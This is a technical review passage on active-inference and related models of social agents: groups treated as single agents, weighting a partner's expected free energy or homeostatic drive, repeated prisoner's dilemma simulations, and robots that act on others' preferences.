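Some proponents of the free energy principle argue that a group with its own Markov blanket is itself an active-inference agent. If so, it should have a generative model, but nobody writes that model down, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the group's behaviour. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) do this in *As One and Many* for simulated groups of 4 to 100 members. The group repeatedly chooses among three options, one of which produces the usually preferred outcome with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. Each member votes, and the group picks an option with probability proportional to the votes it received.

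The researchers fitted a single-agent model to the group's choices, estimating only their precision. A group of identical members had the same precision as each member. A group that always followed the majority was much more precise than its members. When members wanted different outcomes, their votes conflicted and the group's precision fell sharply.

A group of determined members with opposing goals can therefore look like one indecisive agent from the outside. This is partly because the fitted model had a fixed preference, so conflict among the members could show up only as noise. Waade and colleagues also set the group's boundary by hand, and the voting members didn't observe one another. Their method can describe how a group behaves as a unit, but a good fit wouldn't establish that its members share the goal in the fitted model.

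### What the leader's help depends on

*Interactive inference* concludes that agents with shared representations would behave in socially oriented ways "without the need of ad-hoc incentives, beyond joint action optimization". This fairly describes the scoring rule. Earlier models added a special term to encourage signalling, but the leader in this model uses the same kind of score as an agent choosing a hut for itself.

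But "beyond joint action optimization" is a large exception. The designers gave the leader a goal variable that includes the follower's part, and they defined success as both agents reaching red, so an uninformed follower is an obstacle to the leader's own success. Two people carrying a sofa call out the turns for much the same reason, even if they dislike each other.

In one 100-trial run of the first simulation, the researchers occasionally switched one agent's belief about the goal from red to blue or the reverse. If both agents were then confident about different colours, neither simply followed the other, and the pair usually needed one or a few trials to resolve the conflict by coming to believe in the same goal again. In this model, an agent cannot keep wanting red while treating the other's wish for blue as a reason to press blue.

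The researchers leave competitive and mixed situations to future work. An agent that can make its goal legible can also hide it. In a competitive version, for example, a leader that succeeded only if the follower chose the wrong button would have reason to stay in the corridor, where its first two moves reveal nothing about its goal.

Suppose the leader could succeed by reaching red alone, while the follower still needed to find the right button. The follower's mistakes would no longer affect the leader's success. The leader might still sometimes take the long route to gain information it had no use for. This would help the follower, but only as a side effect of the leader seeking information about the joint goal, and it should disappear if the designers removed the follower's part from the goal variable. An experimenter could test this by changing the leader's success condition and goal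 variable separately and counting how often the leader takes the long route in each case. For the leader to keep taking it after both changes, its score would need a term for how well the outcome matches the follower's own preferences.

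## How can another agent's free energy be written into an agent's own objective?

Researchers have added a term for another agent's preferences to an agent's objective in three ways: by copying the other's preferences into the agent's own, by giving the other's score a weight in the agent's choices, and by tying the agent's bodily needs to the other's.

A model can also cover several agents without including one agent's free energy in another's objective. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues, 2024) treats two robot arms as parts of one environment and sets a preference for where an object should end up. The arms cooperate to move the object, but neither has preferences that the other could take into account.

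### Taking on the other's preferences

Suppose the agent has its own preference distribution, $P_{\text{self}}(o)$, and an estimate of the other's, $P_{\text{other}}(o)$. A simple way to combine them is to average their logarithms:

$$\ln P_{\text{mix}}(o) = (1-\lambda)\ln P_{\text{self}}(o) + \lambda \ln P_{\text{other}}(o) + \text{constant}$$

The agent then plans as before, with $P_{\text{mix}}$ in place of its own preferences. The weight on the other agent's preferences, λ, ranges from 0 (only the agent's own preferences count) to 1 (only the other's count).

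Okada and Yanagisawa (2022), in *Modeling Human Prediction and Robot Compassion for Passing Behavior*, apply the general idea to a simulated robot that meets a person in a corridor. The robot pursues both its own goal and what it thinks the person wants, which they call compassion. In *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020), an agent infers others' preferences from the emotions they express, and its own preferences can shift towards theirs. A table of numbers between 0 and 1 represents the agent's beliefs about how much each individual influences every other individual's preferences.

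The agent needs to know what the other wants, but not what the other believes. It also has to keep track of whose outcomes the preferences concern. If it learns that the warden likes being warm and simply adds "warm" to its own preferences, it will want more warmth for itself rather than for him, and may burn the last of the wood.

If the agent is wrong about what the other wants, it will pursue the wrong outcome as though it were its own goal. This isn't always worse than ignoring the other. In Okada and Yanagisawa's simulations, a robot that was wrong about the person's preferences sometimes still caused less surprise than one with no compassion.

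When interests conflict, averaging the preferences gives an odd compromise. Suppose the agent and the warden must spend the night in the same hut. The agent prefers hut A by 0.9 to 0.1, and the warden prefers hut B by the same margin. At λ = 0.5, the combined preference is 0.5 for each hut. Tossing a coin matches this distribution exactly, so its risk is zero, while choosing either hut outright has a risk of 0.69 nats. The agent chooses the coin toss, which looks fair, only because risk is lowest when the distribution of outcomes matches the preferred one. An agent that considered only the average preference for the outcomes would be indifferent between the coin and either hut.

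### Weighing the other's score

The second construction leaves the agent's preferences alone and scores each action twice, once for itself and once for the other:

$$G(a) = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}}(a) + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}(a)$$

Albarracin and colleagues use this formula for repeated games. They argue that expected free energy can express the agent's preferences, the partner's welfare and the value of information in the same units, so the agent can weigh them against each other. They concede that other kinds of agent could make the same trade-off, but say that designers would have to add the terms for the partner and for exploration separately. *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (2024) builds empathy into active inference for mobile robots.

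Take a person who is looking for a café. She prefers ending up in the café to ending up elsewhere by 0.9 to 0.1, and she doesn't know which of two doors leads there. The agent does know. If it leaves her to guess, she has an even chance of finding the café, and her risk is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

If the agent shows her the door, she is certain to find the café and her risk falls to $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats. Showing her costs the agent 0.3 nats, perhaps because it has to walk back down the corridor, while leaving her costs it nothing. Helping has the better score when the weighted benefit to her exceeds the weighted cost to the agent:

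$$\lambda(0.511 - 0.105) > (1-\lambda)(0.3)$$

This holds when λ is greater than about 0.425.

The agent chooses through a softmax, so its behaviour changes gradually around that point. With a precision of $\gamma = 4$, the agent shows her the door with probability 0.55 at λ = 0.5 and 0.74 at λ = 0.8. Even at λ = 1, when its own cost no longer counts, it leaves her to guess roughly one time in six.

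The formula treats a conflict of interests as a trade-off. The agent will show her the door if doing so raises its own free energy by at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the amount it lowers hers. This limit is 0.41 nats at λ = 0.5 and 3.65 nats at λ = 0.9, and it does not depend on whether she would do the same for the agent.

The agent needs an estimate of what she wants and a forecast of what she will do if it doesn't help. Errors in either can matter more than the value of λ. If the agent wrongly thinks she wants the bookshop behind the other door, it may accept a loss of 0.3 nats to take her there, and her risk under her real preferences will be 2.303 nats. A higher λ makes the agent more likely to take her to the wrong place.

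The agent can also fail to help if it misjudges how strongly she feels. Suppose it believes that she prefers the café by only 0.6 to 0.4. It then calculates her risk as 0.020 nats if she guesses and 0.511 if she is certain to arrive, because an even chance of arriving is closer to that preferred distribution than certainty is. The agent would have no reason to show her the door, however large λ is. With these two doors, showing her lowers her risk only if her preference for the café is above 0.8.

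### Whose beliefs count

Weighing scores and averaging preferences have more in common than their formulas suggest. If the agent uses the same predicted outcomes, $Q$, for both parties, then

$$(1-\lambda)D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P_{\text{self}}] + \lambda D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P_{\text{other}}] = D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P_{\text{mix}}] + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every action, so both methods rank the actions in the same order when only risk counts. The coin toss between huts therefore ranks first under either method. The rankings can differ when the agent scores the other's outcomes using the other's beliefs, or when it includes what the other would learn in the score.

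Suppose the person looking for the café is certain that it is behind the left door, but it is behind the right one. She expects to reach the café, so an agent that computes $G_{\text{other}}$ from her beliefs gets a risk of 0.105 nats whether or not it intervenes, and has no reason to speak up. An agent that uses its own knowledge expects her to miss the café without help, which gives a risk of 2.303 nats, and it will help if λ is above 0.12.

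The agent's own beliefs, which this seems to favour, are better only when the agent is right. If the agent has mixed up the doors, it will redirect someone who was heading for the right door. It also can't ignore her beliefs altogether, since it needs them to predict which door she will take.

Albarracin and colleagues separate predicting a partner's move from working out how the partner would fare. To predict the move, their agent scores the partner's options using the partner's estimate of what the agent will do, which is based on the agent's past moves. To work out how the partner would fare, the agent uses the move it is considering and averages the partner's payoff over the predicted replies. The partner's beliefs therefore affect the predicted replies, but the agent evaluates the result from its own point of view.

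Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, start from a definition of well-being. They equate an agent's well-being with the log probability of its data under its own generative model:

$$\text{well-being} = \ln P(d) = -\text{harm}$$

Harm on this definition is an agent's surprise, measured in nats. Another agent can only estimate it, and Da Costa and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on how well that agent has modelled the one harmed. They describe alignment as conforming to someone else's model of how the world should be, but note that a rock lying still may conform to it without helping. The λ formula avoids this problem because it compares actions, so concern for the other agent gives no reason to choose an action that makes no difference to the other's score.

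### Whether the other's learning counts

Expected free energy is lower for actions expected to yield information, so an agent that weights all of $G_{\text{other}}$ values the other's learning, while an agent that weights only the preference term does not.

Suppose the agent is choosing between the two huts for a guest with the beliefs and preferences from the original example. An agent that weighs the guest's whole score sends them to hut A, where they would learn whether the stove is lit. An agent that weighs only risk, or only average cost, sends them to draughty hut B, which is more likely to be warm. A guest who is leaving in the morning would probably prefer hut B.

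In the café example, going through a door tells the person for certain whether the café is there, so ambiguity is zero and risk equals the whole of $G_{\text{other}}$ from the moment she sets off. The same total can also be written as average cost minus expected information, which makes it easier to see how her learning affects the threshold.

| What the agent counts for her, in nats | She guesses | The agent shows her | λ above which it helps |
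|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score from the moment she sets off | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.425 |
| Average cost only | 1.204 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| Whole score, including what she learns from being shown | 0.511 | −0.588 | 0.21 |

If she guesses, her average loss is 1.204 nats, but she also gains 0.693 nats of information by finding out where the door leads. Counting that information makes guessing look better for her, so the agent helps only at a higher λ. If the agent also counts what she would learn from being shown, the information gain is the same either way and the threshold returns to 0.21. Saying only that the agent "minimises the other's expected free energy" does not specify which threshold applies.

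Albarracin and colleagues define $G_{\text{other}}$ as the partner's average cost, which is its expected payoff with the sign reversed, and include no information term. In the version that learns about its partner, the agent's total score has an information term that rewards it for discovering how much weight the partner gives to others. The agent may therefore give up some payoff to learn what its partner is like, but not to help its partner learn something.

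Da Costa and colleagues' measure of harm also appears to lead to average cost. Averaging surprise over the observations an action is likely to bring gives the cost term, with no separate term that rewards learning.

### One weight or two

It may seem restrictive to use a single λ, since someone could care a great deal about both themselves and others, or very little about either. A more general formula has two weights:

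$$G(a) = w_{\text{self}}\,G_{\text{self}}(a) + w_{\text{other}}\,G_{\text{other}}(a)$$

Albarracin and colleagues show that, when both weights are positive, the second weight adds nothing except a change in precision. The softmax multiplies the whole score by $\gamma$, so the same choices result from

$$\lambda = \frac{w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{self}} + w_{\text{other}}}, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma\,(w_{\text{self}} + w_{\text{other}})$$

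For example, weights of 1 and 0.5 with a precision of 4 are equivalent to λ = 1/3 with a precision of 6. Doubling both weights leaves λ unchanged and makes the agent more decisive, just as doubling the precision would. Albarracin and colleagues checked this equivalence by multiplying both weights by a constant in one set of simulations and the precision by the same constant in another. With matching random seeds, the agents made identical choices.

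The equivalence assumes that every term in the score scales together. If the agent also receives a fixed bonus for its own learning, doubling both weights halves the relative importance of the bonus, which can change how the agent ranks its actions.

A negative $w_{\text{other}}$ represents spite, which no λ between 0 and 1 can represent, because the agent counts the other's loss as a gain. Suppose the agent's weights are 0.6 for itself and −0.4 for the person looking for the café, and sending her through the wrong door would raise its own free energy by 0.3 nats. Misdirecting her scores −0.74, which is lower than the −0.20 for leaving her alone, so the agent misdirects her. A merely selfish agent would leave her alone. If the only options were to help her or leave her alone, both agents would leave her alone, and an observer couldn't easily tell spite from indifference.

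A negative $w_{\text{self}}$ represents self-abnegation, in which the agent counts its own loss as a gain. With weights of −0.4 for itself and 0.6 for her, it would walk her to the door even if she already knew the way, because it values the inconvenience. An agent at λ = 1 ignores its own losses but doesn't seek them out.

The conversion formula is not useful for describing pure spite. Weights of 0 and −1 give λ = 1, the same value as for a perfect altruist, and a negative precision, which makes the agent favour whatever is worst for the other agent.

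### Coupling one body's needs to another's

Homeostasis is the regulation of bodily states, such as energy and temperature, within the range that an organism needs to survive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, use it to give one agent a stake in another's condition. Their agents use reinforcement learning instead of active inference, so they learn from rewards and don't minimise expected free energy. Each agent has a drive, $D$, that grows as its body moves away from the preferred state, and it receives a reward when the drive falls. The coupling adds the partner's drive to the agent's own:

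$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

In the simplest task, an agent's energy is either high or low, and the drive is the surprise of that state under a preference distribution that assigns 0.95 to high and 0.05 to low. The drive is therefore 0.05 nats when energy is high and 3.00 nats when it is low. The coupled drive is a weighted sum of two surprises. Converting the two weights to one makes $w = 0.5$ equivalent to λ = 1/3.

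Only one agent has food. At each step it can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes its partner's energy high. An agent with high energy that isn't fed has a 0.1 chance of dropping to low. Without the coupling, passing food is never in the possessor's interest. With it, an agent that looked one step ahead would behave as follows:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Better action at $w = 0.5$ | Reason |
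|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Pass | It removes 1.47 nats of coupled drive and risks an average of 0.29 |
| High | High | Eat | It prevents an average rise of 0.29 nats, against 0.15 for passing |
| Low | High | Eat | The possessor has the greater need |
| Low | Low | Eat | The possessor's hunger counts twice as much |

The possessor thus shares when it would lose little by doing so, but feeds itself first when both are hungry. In the first case, it would share at any $w$ above 0.1, or λ above 0.09. In the last, it would feed its partner first only if $w$ were above 1. Agents that learn to plan further ahead may not follow these rules exactly.

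An agent with the coupling doesn't need a model of its partner to benefit from it during training, because the simulation can supply the partner's drive directly as part of the reward. But the agent does need to observe its partner's state to help at the right time. In their earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) found that agents with the coupling but no view of the partner's energy passed food more or less indiscriminately. Agents that could see the partner's need but had no coupling didn't learn to help.

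The 2025 version also covers the case where the possessor must estimate its partner's energy. Each agent outwardly expresses its energy level. The possessor learns to decode expressions by comparing the ones it produces with its own energy level, then applies the same decoder to its partner. This works because the simulation makes both agents express hunger in the same way. If the decoder mistook hunger for contentment, the coupling would reward the possessor for leaving its partner hungry. In one task, pairs with an untrained decoder generally survived less time, though still longer than pairs with no coupling.

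Yoshida and Man describe the agents' internal states as coupled, but their formula adds the partner's drive to the possessor's and leaves the possessor's energy unchanged. If the states were literally coupled, the partner's hunger would lower the possessor's own energy, and the possessor could make up the loss by eating more. Because the formula adds the drives instead, eating more can't remove the partner's share, so the possessor has to get its partner fed. But if the partner's share depends on an estimate from its expression, a possessor that could cover its partner's face, or make it look well fed, might get the same relief without giving up any food.

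## What happens when agents give weight to a partner's outcomes in a repeated dilemma?

In the café and food-sharing examples, only one party had a choice. When both choose, the effect of helping depends on what the other does, and a partner may exploit a generous agent. Albarracin and colleagues tested the λ formula by having agents with different values of λ play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They published the work in February 2026 and revised it heavily in August. The results below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

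The rules are the same as in the game that Demekas and colleagues studied, but the payoffs differ. The agent's own points come first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, a self-interested agent scores higher by defecting than by cooperating, by 2 points if its partner cooperates and by 1 if its partner defects. But two agents that reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game can give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, but only if the agent considers future rounds, which most of the agents in these experiments don't.

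### Forecasting the partner's move

After each round, both agents see exactly what each of them did, so an agent is uncertain only about what its partner will do next. To make its basic forecast, the agent scores the partner's options in light of its own past moves, as described earlier. This gives $p$, the predicted probability that the partner will cooperate.

The agent can also try to infer what kind of partner it has by using a particle filter, which keeps many guesses, called particles, and gives more weight to those that predict the partner's moves well. Each particle specifies the partner's traits, including any bias towards cooperating and the partner's own other-regarding weight, $\lambda_j$. After the partner moves, the agent multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that move under that particle, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

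Suppose there are only two particles with equal weight. One describes a generous partner that cooperates with probability 0.9, and the other a selfish partner that cooperates with probability 0.2. The predicted probability of cooperation is their average, 0.55. If the partner then cooperates, the generous particle's weight rises to 0.82 and the predicted probability for the next round rises to 0.77.

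The agent combines the two forecasts:

$$p = r\,p_{\text{learned}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{history}}$$

The reliability $r$ depends on how concentrated the particles' weights are. Early in a game, many particles remain plausible, so the agent relies mostly on the history-based forecast. While the filter is running, the agent's score also includes the bonus for learning about its partner.

The filter can predict a partner's behaviour well without identifying how much the partner cares ($\lambda_j$). A partner that keeps cooperating may have a high $\lambda_j$ or just a bias towards cooperating. In the first version, an agent facing a partner with $\lambda_j$ = 0.7 inferred a strong cooperative bias, and one facing a partner with $\lambda_j$ = 0.1 inferred a bias towards defection. These inferences predict the partner's usual behaviour, but not what it would do if the payoffs changed.

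### When cooperation scores better

On average, the agent earns $3p$ points if it cooperates and $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$ if it defects, so it earns $1 + p$ fewer points by cooperating. The partner earns an average of $3p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 2p$ points if the agent cooperates and $1 - p$ if the agent defects, so the partner earns $4 - p$ more points when the agent cooperates.

Albarracin and colleagues define $G_{\text{self}}$ and $G_{\text{other}}$ as these average payoffs with the sign reversed. Cooperation has the better score when the weighted gain to the partner exceeds the weighted cost to the agent:

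$$\lambda(4-p) > (1-\lambda)(1+p)$$

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling the $\lambda p$ terms leaves

$$5\lambda > p + 1$$

The threshold depends on the forecast as follows:

| Predicted chance that the partner cooperates | Cost to the agent | Gain to the partner | λ above which cooperation scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

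The agent favours cooperation when λ is above 0.4 and defection when λ is below 0.2, whatever it predicts its partner will do. Between these values, it prefers to cooperate with a partner it expects to defect and to defect against one it expects to cooperate, because cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff less, and raises the partner's more, when the partner defects. For two agents in this range, the weighting turns the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, in which each would like to defect while the other cooperates.

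This dependence on the forecast comes from the payoffs. If cooperating always took 1 point from the agent and gave the partner 3, the agent would favour cooperation at any λ above 0.25. In a single round, it would not need to forecast the partner's move.

Game theorists had already put other players' payoffs into a player's objective. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) reviews several such models, including one by Caragiannis and colleagues that gives weight $1-\delta$ to a player's own costs and $\delta$ to everyone else's. Apt and Schäfer ask what multiple of the group's total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff to make the group's best outcome stable. In the game above, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 points and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the multiple is 2. Each player then counts its own points three times and its partner's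 twice, which is equivalent to λ = 0.4. This comparison does not settle whether expected free energy adds anything to these game-theoretic formulas.

### Why the published threshold is above 0.4

The agent doesn't always take the better-scoring action. It cooperates with probability

$$P(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(5\lambda - p - 1)}}$$

When an agent is certain its partner will cooperate, at a precision of $\gamma = 4$ it cooperates with probability 0.12 at λ = 0.3, 0.50 at λ = 0.4 and 0.88 at λ = 0.5.

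Albarracin and colleagues report two critical values, 0.420 and 0.451. Both are above 0.4, unlike in the derivation, because in their formula the forecast depends on the agent's own current move. The agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.881 if it cooperates itself, and with probability 0.998 if it defects. The choice rule gives these probabilities for a partner with λ = 0.5 and $\gamma = 4$ that knows the agent's move in advance. Such a partner is more likely to cooperate with a defector, for the reason given above.

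With these forecasts, defecting appears to make the partner more cooperative, so the agent needs a higher λ to prefer cooperation. Cooperation scores better when $5.584\lambda > 2.348$, or λ > 0.420. The agents actually move simultaneously, so the partner can't respond to a move it hasn't seen. An agent that uses the same $p$ for both of its options is never indifferent at a λ above 0.4.

Mutual cooperation rises most steeply with λ at λ = 0.451. If the agents choose independently, the probability of mutual cooperation is the square of each agent's probability of cooperating. That square rises fastest when each agent cooperates with probability 2/3, which requires cooperation to lead defection by $\ln 2/\gamma$, or 0.173 points at $\gamma = 4$. This lead moves the critical λ from 0.420 to 0.451. The two values would be almost equal for agents with much higher precision.

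### What matched pairs did

When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose from about a fifth of rounds at λ = 0.3 to nearly all at λ = 0.7. The table compares the published rates with those the choice rule gives for $\gamma = 4$ under two assumptions about the agents' forecasts.

| Shared λ | Revision | Rule, if forecasts match actual cooperation rates | First version | Rule, if each always expects defection |
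|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.782 | 0.776 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.547 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A short formula thus nearly reproduces most of the simulated rates. It may also explain why pairs in the first version cooperated at much lower values of λ. Their behaviour fits agents that expected to be betrayed almost every time, as an agent would if it assumed that its partner cared only about its own points. The rates in the revision fit agents with roughly accurate forecasts. If this is right, agents near the threshold became less cooperative because they expected less betrayal from each other.

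Albarracin and colleagues also tested whether agents that could predict their partner would cooperate without giving weight to its outcomes. Agents that inferred their partner's traits but had λ = 0 never reached mutual cooperation, while agents with the same ability and λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds.

The comparison is clean, but the result at λ = 0 was close to inevitable. When an agent gives no weight to its partner's outcomes, it expects defection to earn $1 + p$ points more than cooperation, and no forecast can reduce that gap below 1. At $\gamma = 4$, such an agent cooperates with probability 0.018 at most, leaving aside the bonus for learning about its partner. The experiment shows that the program behaves as its formula implies, and that better forecasts don't lead an agent to cooperate if it gives no weight to its partner's outcomes.

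Cooperation doesn't always require concern for the partner. Demekas and colleagues built agents that gave no weight to each other's payoffs, yet many pairs settled into mutual cooperation. An observer who saw only a long run of mutual cooperation couldn't tell those pairs from a pair with λ = 0.7.

The effect of inferring the partner's traits when λ is above zero is less settled. In the first version, inference slightly reduced mutual cooperation with a partner whose λ was 0.7, from 45.0% to 43.2% for an agent with λ = 0.2 and from 87.0% to 85.6% for one with λ = 0.3. Albarracin and colleagues explained that an agent that knows its partner is reliable has more to gain by defecting, which agrees with the derivation. In the revision, they report that inference modestly helps cooperation near the threshold. But they give very different rates in two places for what appears to be the same setting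 without inference, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Mutual cooperation rises so steeply with λ that the change resembles a phase transition, and the first version of the paper sometimes called it one. For the revision, the researchers ran games of 200, 350 and 500 rounds and calculated a statistic that physicists use to identify such transitions. The statistic departed from its usual value only in a narrow window, centred on λ = 0.425 in the two shorter games and 0.450 in the longest, and the departure shrank as the games got longer. At a genuine transition of the relevant kind, the curves for games of different lengths would have crossed near a common value. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that the change is sharp but continuous, as expected from a softmax.

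### Concern without conditions

An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected and earned nothing, even though it soon predicted the partner's moves almost perfectly. Against a self-interested partner, it fell behind by 4.9 points per round, out of a largest possible gap of 5.

Accurately predicting that its partner will defect doesn't protect the agent, because the prediction makes it more likely to cooperate. Once the agent is sure of defection, it loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 4. With λ = 0.6, the weighted loss is 0.4 and the weighted gain is 2.4. At $\gamma = 4$, the agent cooperates with probability 0.9997, slightly more often than if it expected its partner to cooperate.

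By its own objective, an agent with λ = 0.6 does as well when it cooperates and its partner defects as when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives it a weighted total of $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 3$, or 3. Cooperating while its partner defects gives it $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 5$, which is also 3. At any λ above 0.6, it prefers its partner getting all 5 points to both of them earning 3. Calling this exploitation requires a standard that the agent's objective lacks, such as fairness or a minimum that the agent should keep for itself.

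Some kinds of care are supposed to continue even when they aren't reciprocated. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* (2023), which compares the repeated prisoner's dilemma and active inference between two agents with Mahayana Buddhism, defines compassion as a wish to relieve others from suffering. That definition doesn't require the others to reciprocate. A nurse doesn't stop treating a patient who can give nothing back. But a constant defector could give something back, and an agent that supports it indefinitely may have nothing left for anyone else. The simulation doesn't represent this depletion, because an agent with no points can keep cooperating forever.

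An obvious remedy is to make concern depend on how the partner behaves. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that values other agents' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they are cooperating in the same way. It infers their preferences, beliefs and strategies from their actions. The paper tests it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a stream of games in which no two interactions are the same.

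When an agent with a fixed λ learns that its partner is selfish, only $p$ changes, and a lower $p$ makes the agent more willing to cooperate. The Bayesian Reciprocator also lowers its weight on the partner. In the game that Albarracin and colleagues use, λ would have to drop below 0.2 before an agent stopped favouring cooperation with a known defector, so halving it from 0.6 to 0.3 would not be enough.

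They suggest that λ in their own agents could similarly respond to the partner's apparent disposition, the history of the game and the agent's internal state. This raises the question of where the weight should come from.

Conditional concern also has a drawback, because an agent can misjudge its partner. In the first version, pairs with high λ usually returned to mutual cooperation soon after one of them defected at random, while pairs with low λ typically got stuck in mutual defection. A fixed high λ makes an agent forgiving because its concern doesn't drop after a single defection. An agent that withdrew its concern too quickly could turn one random defection into lasting mutual defection.

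The risk is greater when agents can't be sure what their partner meant to do. In the model with λ, agents observe every move correctly, but because they choose by softmax, a well-disposed partner still sometimes defects. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies a version of the game in which an agent's move can differ from the one it intended. Its active-inference agent treats the partner's intention as a hidden state and includes the chance of a slip in its generative model. An agent with conditional concern would need something similar to tell a slip from a change in its partner's intentions.

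### Looking further ahead

All the results so far come from agents that consider only the current round. Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents that plan several rounds ahead. These agents list every possible sequence of their own moves, predict the partner's responses, and average the score over the planned rounds. An agent that plans three rounds ahead compares eight sequences.

Their conclusions about planning changed between versions. In the first version, extending the planning horizon from one round to three reduced mutual cooperation between agents with λ = 0.3 from 78.2% to 59.7%. The lowest tested λ at which pairs cooperated in at least 80% of rounds rose from 0.35 to 0.45. The researchers explained that the temptation to defect adds up when an agent plans over several rounds, and warned that improving an AI system's planning without also increasing its concern for others could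 make it less cooperative.

Part of that drop may come from how the planner averages over the rounds in its plan. With a three-round horizon, the immediate effect of the next move counts for only a third as much. Unless later rounds make up the difference, this has the same effect as lowering the agent's precision, which makes its choices more random. The first version's results fit this pattern. Longer planning raised mutual cooperation from 0.014 to 0.038 at λ = 0.1, where agents mostly defected. It barely changed the rate at λ = 0.2, where choices were already close to random, and lowered it at every higher λ tested. Greater temptation to defect would explain the decreases at higher λ, but not the increase at λ = 0.1.

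The revision reports that the effect of planning further ahead on cooperation depends on the partner. Between agents with the same λ, planning further ahead slightly lowered cooperation near the threshold. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, planning further ahead raised cooperation from 0.470 to 0.947.

Even a selfish agent can do better against a tit-for-tat partner by planning ahead. Suppose the agent knows that its partner plays tit-for-tat and will cooperate this round. Defecting twice earns the agent 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. Cooperating first and then defecting earns it 3 and then 5, for a total of 8. An agent that looks two rounds ahead therefore cooperates now and plans to defect next round. When the next round comes, it makes a new two-round plan and reaches the same conclusion, so it keeps cooperating.

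High cooperation with tit-for-tat is therefore weak evidence of concern. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may produce some of the cooperation that λ produces in their model, especially when games have no known end, agents can choose their partners, or others can find out how an agent has behaved. They expect adding reputation to lower the λ needed for cooperation.

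An experimenter could separate the two motives by telling the agent that the current round is the last and that nobody else will learn what it does. A selfish planner would then defect against tit-for-tat, while an agent with λ well above 0.4 would usually keep cooperating.

### What this agent's concern consists of

The two versions also differ in how they describe λ. In the first version's discussion, Albarracin and colleagues asked what separates "computational empathy" from genuine empathic concern and said their framework could not yet resolve the question. They were bolder in its conclusion, where they looked forward to agents that are "built to care". In the revision, they limited λ to concern, the motivational part of empathy, and treated the agent's model of its partner as the basis for perspective-taking.

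The restricted description fits what the simulations can show. The partner's payoff affects the agent's choice, and the agent will give up points to raise that payoff. But the experimenters set λ before the game and it stays fixed throughout, so the agent can't become fonder of a partner, tire of helping, or decide that the partner has had enough help.

Much of the active-inference machinery also has little effect on these choices. The game has four possible outcomes and the agents observe them without error, so they have almost nothing hidden to infer about the current state. Each agent has a standard generative model with its own prior preferences, but a separate module selects its moves using the payoff table instead of those preferences. $G_{\text{other}}$ measures only the partner's expected payoff.

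The biggest simplification is that the agent already knows what its partner wants, because the designers give both players the same table for valuing points. An agent with λ = 0.6 therefore can't misjudge its partner's preferences, as a person might by taking someone to the bookshop when she wanted the café. The agent uses a particle filter to infer how its partner tends to behave and how much the partner cares about others, but not which outcomes the partner prefers.

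A harder test would give each agent a payoff table that the other couldn't see. For example, a partner might value a quick end to the game more than points, and the agent would have to infer this from the partner's moves before it could help. Albarracin and colleagues note that the prisoner's dilemma can't test perspective-taking when the agents have different information. They plan to use tasks in which agents must communicate, and grid worlds in which agents gather resources and choose partners. There, agents would have to recognise defection from a pattern of behaviour, because no single move would be labelled as defection.

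## Which robots and simulated bodies act on another's preferences or needs?

The agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma knew what each outcome was worth to their partner, and they had only two moves. A robot that meets someone in a corridor has to work out what they want and then find a path that suits them. Several groups have built robots or simulated agents that respond to another's preferences or bodily needs. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and little of it concerns real people.

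### Making room for others

A robot can keep out of people's way without taking any account of what they want. If it only avoids collisions, it has no reason to let someone through first because they are in a hurry. For example, Fukuyama, Ohsita and Murata, in *Proposal for warehouse robot control method based on active inference*, simulate a delivery robot among workers who move around and sometimes disappear into blind spots. The robot observes whether workers or obstacles are present, and its generative model covers its own position and the state of the warehouse. In simulations with different numbers of workers and with or without blind spots, it delivered safely even when it was uncertain where the workers were or would go next.

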